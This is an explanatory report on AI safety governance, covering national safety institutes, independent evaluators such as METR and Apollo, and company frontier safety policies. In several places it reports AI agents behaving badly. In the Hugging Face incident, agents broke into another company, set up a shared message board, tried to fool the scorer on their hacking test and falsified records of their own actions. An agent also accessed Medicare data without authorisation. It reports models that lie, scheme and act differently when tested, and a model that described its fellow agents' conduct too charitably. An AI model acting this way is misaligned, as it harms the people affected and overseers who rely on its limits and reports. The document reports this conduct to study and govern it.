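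Jade Leung, then the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Sydney in May 2025. Olivia Shen, who directs the strategic technologies programme at the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, told The New York Times that she had helped organise the visit. On 7 May Leung spoke at a one-day meeting of 60 experts, which the centre summarised in *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI* (2025). She also talked with senior government policymakers, according to the centre's *New report spotlights governance challenges in the age of AI* (2025).

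Shen couldn't commit the government to anything, but she could help bring together someone who had built an institute and the people who might build the next one. Another speaker was Meghan Quinn, head of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which later housed the Australian institute. According to its *Economic security dialogue series* (2025), the centre convened the meeting in close cooperation with Quinn's department. Leung was therefore talking to officials who had already decided the subject was worth their time. The meeting's rules barred participants from identifying who said what, so it is hard to know whether she changed anyone's mind.

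Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic as industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Charlton told reporters that Australia had committed at Seoul to creating an institute and that "today the government is delivering on that commitment" (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

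The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released its internal brief on the decision, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), under freedom of information law. The brief shows that officials planned the announcement for 25 November 2025, a week before the government's National AI Plan and nine days before a meeting of the international network of institutes. It links the decision to the declarations that Australia had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The unredacted parts don't mention Good Ancestors or Leung, but much of the brief is blacked out.

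The Seoul promise is therefore the best-documented cause. The campaigners probably made the promise harder to forget during the 18 months the government took to act on it. Leung's visit may have helped officials design the institute, but the evidence that it changed the decision is weak.

The campaigners got the institute, but not the Australian AI Act they had also asked for, with mandatory safeguards for high-risk systems. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced a planned advisory body that was expected to develop such safeguards.

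The institute began work in April 2026 as a branch of the department, with four teams and no statutory powers. Kate Conroy, who had led the air force's work on AI, runs it. In May the institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods. In a July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said that the institute had tested frontier models in its first month and employed former staff of the British institute and Google DeepMind. It was also working with the non-profit Gradient Institute to study how risks arise when many AI agents interact, even if each one follows its rules.

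### The European and Chinese alternatives

The EU AI Office differs from the British institute in its origin and powers. The European Commission opened it in early 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before Bletchley. The office has a unit for AI safety and cooperates with the institutes, but has much greater legal powers. It can demand information from companies that make general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine those companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

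The Act's best-known promoters, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, had formal authority as the members of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the law. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued that makers of the most general models should regulate themselves, but the Parliament insisted on binding rules. It is less clear whether the office can test models as well as it can regulate them. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues doubted that it would be at the forefront of evaluation, given its resources and its access to the leading companies.

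China built a network out of existing organisations. An early version, the Chinese AI Safety Network, had few government links, and Araujo and colleagues could find little public information about its work. A better-connected coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented itself at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its backers included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who advises the government on AI. It brought together universities and laboratories and gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. This suggests that China was imitating at least the institutes' diplomatic role. Within two months of the summit, The Strategist was citing China's new institute as a reason for Australia to create one.

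The association can't compel Chinese companies to do anything, but the state can. Before the association existed, a Chinese standards committee had issued technical guidance that covered testing generative AI. The committee told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as models copying themselves, but required no specific measures against them.

### Yoshua Bengio's report

Yoshua Bengio has influenced governments without holding government office. At Bletchley, 30 jurisdictions commissioned the review of AI risks that he chairs with the British institute's support. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries also took part, according to the *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

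The report's original terms ruled out policy recommendations, so it can't commit a government to anything. Governments also do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the UN climate panel's summaries. This makes the report easier to ignore, but governments that disagree about regulation can take part because none has to accept a proposed policy.

Officials can cite the report as a source that is hard to dismiss as the opinion of one company or country. In his July speech, Charlton cited its finding that models were showing early signs of deception and cheating, then defended the Australian institute's work on keeping models under control, a remedy he chose himself.

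Bengio makes his own recommendations outside the review. In October 2026 he was among around 400 scientists who called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Keeping these campaigns separate helps protect the review's neutrality, although a government that dislikes his proposals might still use them to question the review.

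### The international network

The Seoul summit also produced a plan for an international network of institutes. Ten members founded the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, so the campaigners' argument that it needed one to take part was only partly right.

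In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government announced that the group would be called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would coordinate it.

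The network mainly works to make tests comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because they use different settings or mark the answers differently. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and record the results, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to concentrate next on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan had already led a joint exercise testing agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. The Department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the details.

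The guide is not binding, and members have their own reasons for taking part. NIST (2026) said that the US centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and that the consensus forming there reflected much of the centre's own work.

Leaders still use summits to make new commitments. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France led a remote meeting on AI safety where OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised to build ways to shut down their models. The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

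### Budgets, staff and access

Few of the newer bodies have the resources their titles suggest. The published figures cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Body | Published funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese institute | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore's institute | $37 million to set up the original research centre in 2022 | Araujo and colleagues |
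| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Araujo and colleagues |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million, over five years | Araujo and colleagues; Dudley-Nicholson |
| Australian institute | A$29.8 million over four years | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

Funding for Australia's institute averages about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a sixteenth of the A$120 million that Dudley-Nicholson gives for the British institute. When the independent senator David Pocock questioned the gap, Ayres replied that the Australian institute would grow stronger over time. Recruitment may also be difficult. Some of the 139 AI specialists Good Ancestors surveyed warned that red tape could put off the best candidates, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026).

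Money doesn't guarantee access either. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos in April 2026. Smaller institutes can still join shared tests, check how models perform in other languages and explain the results to their own regulators. In the network's recent papers, the French institute advised on what to test when resources are limited, recommending light tests first and testing more thoroughly only where those find something.

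Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator with powers that Britain has not given its own institute. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government announced the regulator two months later. It would evaluate models independently and could penalise companies, according to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. The government plans to introduce the necessary law in 2027.

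## How did independent evaluators gain a place?

A small team at a Californian non-profit was testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic months before any government had an institute to test AI. The team had no public money or support from a minister, so it depended even more than the institutes did on companies agreeing to give it access. By November 2026, its successor had staff working inside Anthropic and an agreement to do similar work at OpenAI.

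### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, built up the evaluations team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether it could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. The model did badly at these tasks, but the team had only early versions and could not retrain them to bring out hidden abilities, so the result was weaker evidence about the version OpenAI released. The tests also produced the TaskRabbit story that Ian Hogarth retold in the Financial Times.

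The team separated from ARC in late 2023 and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It relies on donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together to fund large charitable projects. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. It also helped design the companies' safety policies.

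By 2025 METR was also checking companies' own arguments that their models were safe. A test can only show how a model behaves on the tasks the tester has thought of. An outside reviewer checks whether the company's evidence supports its public claims, and so needs to see that evidence. In a pilot review for Anthropic, METR (2025) read the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy, as well as an unredacted critique by the company's internal stress-testing team. METR also used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that mattered most to its argument, but could not publish the answers at the time.

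METR's reviews in 2026 tested its independence more publicly. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company in public without losing access, but it comes from only one company, which advertises its openness.

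Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded in London in 2023, has a narrower subject: scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. At the Bletchley summit, Apollo showed a version of GPT-4 playing a stock trader in a simulation. The model acted on an insider tip and then lied about it to its manager. Since then, Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and has found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Apollo has concentrated on what models are inclined to do, whereas METR built its reputation on measuring what they can do. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem it studies.

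### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR had a proposal ready, consistent with Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. On 28 July it published a plan for how outsiders could investigate an AI's behaviour after such an incident, and on 29 July it agreed terms with OpenAI. The two had presumably been talking before then.

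Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the work in unusual detail. They had seven questions to answer, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid what they were doing. Six closely matched METR's published plan, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

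The investigators could not carry out other parts of the plan, which were to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's security, its own investigation and its proposed fixes were also out of scope. Outside findings on these matters would have been the most uncomfortable for the company.

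Within the agreed scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing.

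The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the automatic scorer for their hacking test worked, so they could fool it, than in stealing the answers. Some had also practised falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, in roughly 7 per cent of the records they examined, but could not rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

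The investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, because many of the records were far too long for three people to get through. The model had taken part in the incident. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and admitted that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to add a statement on the first page, where they said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. This gave OpenAI a reason to limit its redactions, because if the evaluators had refused to make that statement, readers would have known that something was missing.

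Access also grew during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators listed what they lacked in their first two reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a much larger set, covering nearly all the agents that had used the message board, and they substantially revised their account. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published conclusions based only on records OpenAI had picked.

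OpenAI and the independent firms published their reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the findings and what OpenAI still had not disclosed. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand or agreed to check it, so METR's name on its own report did not guarantee that OpenAI's was accurate.

METR wants later investigations to go further, with outside experts able to run the models involved and study their training data. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted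 a law giving investigators of serious incidents the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's transport accident investigators have. Those investigators can examine a crash without the airline's permission, whereas METR could not have overridden a refusal from OpenAI.

### Amodei's pledge and Altman's reply

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. They might spot trouble earlier than evaluators who arrive after an accident and have to reconstruct what happened from the surviving records. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedding evaluators the first step in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. He cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons.

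Amodei wanted every frontier company to give a team of outsiders "employee-like access". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei ordered this step at Anthropic himself, but his other two, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, needed other people's agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was a good idea and OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

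Negotiating the terms took longer. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. According to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company had recently become more open in negotiations. It is hard to say how much METR's proposal contributed, because the press reports and Amodei's public promise also put pressure on the company.

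Under the agreement, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the removed material.

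Anthropic is developing three tiers of independent evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest carry out narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier. It had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was reviewing part of the August one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that second review.

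OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the programme as a pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the organisations would have access to some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needed. OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord. It was also under pressure from California, whose attorney general sued the company that week, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

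The researchers going in had different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, a research laboratory, planned a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which tries to work out what happens inside models, would help OpenAI debug them during training. Its main audience was OpenAI's researchers, so it was closer to a consultant than an auditor.

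Critics quickly compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve individual team members and choose which staff they could speak to. It could also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, included criticism from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said employees tell evaluators what they are missing. In the same story, OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen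 the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the partners were credible and that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, which he read as an apparent retreat to the weaker promise.

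| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed | ITPro; Mother Jones |
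| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview | Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Mother Jones |

The companies had agreed to publication, but by the end of November none of these embedded teams had shown how it would handle an unwelcome finding.

### Ball, Fathom and the state laws

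Dean Ball, an American policy writer, thought governments could create a market for private oversight by giving companies a legal reason to join it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the state authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers voluntarily. If a developer took part and met a higher standard of care, the law would protect it from being sued when customers misused its models to harm someone.

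Ball argued that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knew which rules would work. Rival private bodies could try different standards and ways of checking compliance, while the government supervised those bodies. He wanted them to look at whole companies, including their internal research and security, because even the most advanced model is soon out of date. The government would still be involved in testing for national security risks.

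The legal protection was the scheme's main incentive for companies and also its most contentious part. People harmed by misuse would lose a possible claim against the developer. Competition among certifiers also carried a risk, because a developer could pick the most lenient one. Ball acknowledged the danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposed safeguards. These would depend on the government noticing lax certifiers and withdrawing their authority, which requires some of the expertise that he doubted a regulator would have.

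Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that became the idea's main promoter. One of its leaders, Andrew Freedman, had coordinated the legalisation of cannabis in Colorado, so he had experience of making rules for a new industry. In the paper's acknowledgements, Ball thanks his contacts for "opportunities for policy entrepreneurship" and names Jack Clark of Anthropic and Chris Painter of METR. Soon after publishing the paper, Ball joined the White House, where he helped write the AI Action Plan, which did not adopt his liability scheme.

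Fathom had more success in California. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Its first version would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in court if sued over injury or damage. The 2025 text of Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report misconduct.

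Both bills became law in September 2026. SB 813 had changed considerably since its introduction, so the first version shows what its backers originally wanted rather than what the law now says. Still, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, had written official recognition of private assessors into law only 17 months after Ball published his framework.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported the measure. The start date is more than a year away, which gives the auditing profession some of the time it needs to grow. The six METR employees at Anthropic are a noticeable share of the people who can do this work.

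### AVERI

Miles Brundage had a similar shortage in mind when he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI until he left in October 2024. He launched the institute in January 2026 to make outside audits of AI companies normal. AVERI works on standards and policy and doesn't plan to carry out audits itself, so it can tell the public what good access looks like without also having to negotiate with a company for access.

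Brundage and his co-authors proposed four "AI assurance levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that was common when AVERI began. The highest would provide evidence strong enough to support a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat. The scale addresses a real problem, because readers told that "independent experts" examined a model can't tell whether those experts spent two days with a chatbot or four months with the training data.

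AVERI also looked for ways to get AI companies audited without waiting for a law. Insurers could refuse to cover unaudited companies, and investors or large customers could demand audits. Any of them might have more influence over an AI company than a think tank does. But this only works if they care about the same risks as the public. A bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether it will leak the bank's data, and may have little interest in whether the next model could escape its developer's control.

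AVERI's early funders included Fathom and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, used to make grants for Open Philanthropy. The small network that promoted public testing before 2023 therefore overlaps with the one building private auditing, and critics of its influence on government could fairly raise the same concerns about its influence on auditing.

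### Can a company's guest be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to admit, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if no one at the company asks for it. This is the critics' main point, and METR's investigators, to their credit, confirmed it in a footnote. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

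Refusing payment helps with only part of this. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, which it needed to analyse the data in the time it had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is hard to apply. One of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, is now part of Accenture, a consultancy that has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude.

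Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

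The strongest protection in the current agreements is the evaluator's right to talk about the agreements' limits. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, and its researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Apollo can explain the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI, a right it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to settle disputes. These terms don't force a company to reveal anything, but they make concealment riskier if the evaluator is willing to endanger the relationship by complaining.

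Under Ball's model, the state can withdraw a certifier's authority, but the developer still chooses its certifier and has the same incentive to choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has a similar problem, because companies in most countries hire their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect audit firms. AB 1405's original plan for a register and a complaints system was a small step toward similar oversight.

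Replacing the companies' consent with a legal duty would deal with the objection more directly. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei meant the five as a minimum and opposed a broad federal law that would override the states' rules. Until a law requires companies to admit evaluators, Anthropic can end the access it chose to give METR.

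## How have people inside AI companies built safety bodies and rules?

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, when no law required one. Companies still decide most of what their policies contain and can usually rewrite them. When outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, one of their jobs was to check whether the companies were following their own safety rules.

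### How a frontier safety policy works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

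For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

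OpenAI first applied this rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

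Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Safety staff can therefore argue strongly for a delay but cannot impose one.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls and continued the rest. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

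OpenAI's posts do not describe a complete halt. The framework allows this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers adequate. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low.

### From ARC Evals to the Seoul commitments

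The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR. In 2023, ARC Evals was advising several organisations on it. Its *Responsible scaling practices* says such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more powerful. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds that outsiders should be able to check whether a company is keeping its promises, and that the company should not change them in a rushed or opaque way.

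Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, similar to the safety levels biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic defined the levels it expected to need soon and left the higher ones largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic issued the policy in the company's name, so it is hard to tell from the document which employees had argued for it.

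Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) divided people who worried about AI. An index page on the forum LessWrong, elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists posts on both sides. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in "RSPs are pauses done right" that companies were more likely to accept a pause with stated conditions for stopping and restarting than an open-ended one. Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI objected in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" that the policies never said how much risk was acceptable. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC, supported the policies but thought governments would still need to regulate.

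Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also supported responsible scaling policies, as a compromise that companies might adopt while people argued over a pause. He later gave the idea a more general name in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay development or deployment if they are not. This lets people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025.

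OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, when Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led its Preparedness team. In May 2024, Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe introduced Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which set "critical capability levels" for hacking, biological threats, autonomy and AI research.

Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". This fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. There is some direct evidence of copying, since OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's policy influenced how it chose which risks to track.

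Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that point.

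The commitments turned a practice of three companies into an international expectation with a deadline, but they were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, though a company can still choose a weak plan. GovAI considers the companies' policies a foundation for these rules.

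### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained this general promise to pause.

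Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

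Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had put competitiveness and growth first.

Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. According to a RAND report it cited, protecting models from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

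Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for removing the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had been in charge of the pledge since becoming Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

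Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a safety roadmap with nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. In some circumstances, outsiders must review the reports. Anthropic keeps a narrower promise to delay, which applies when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

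In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also feared the effect on other companies: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

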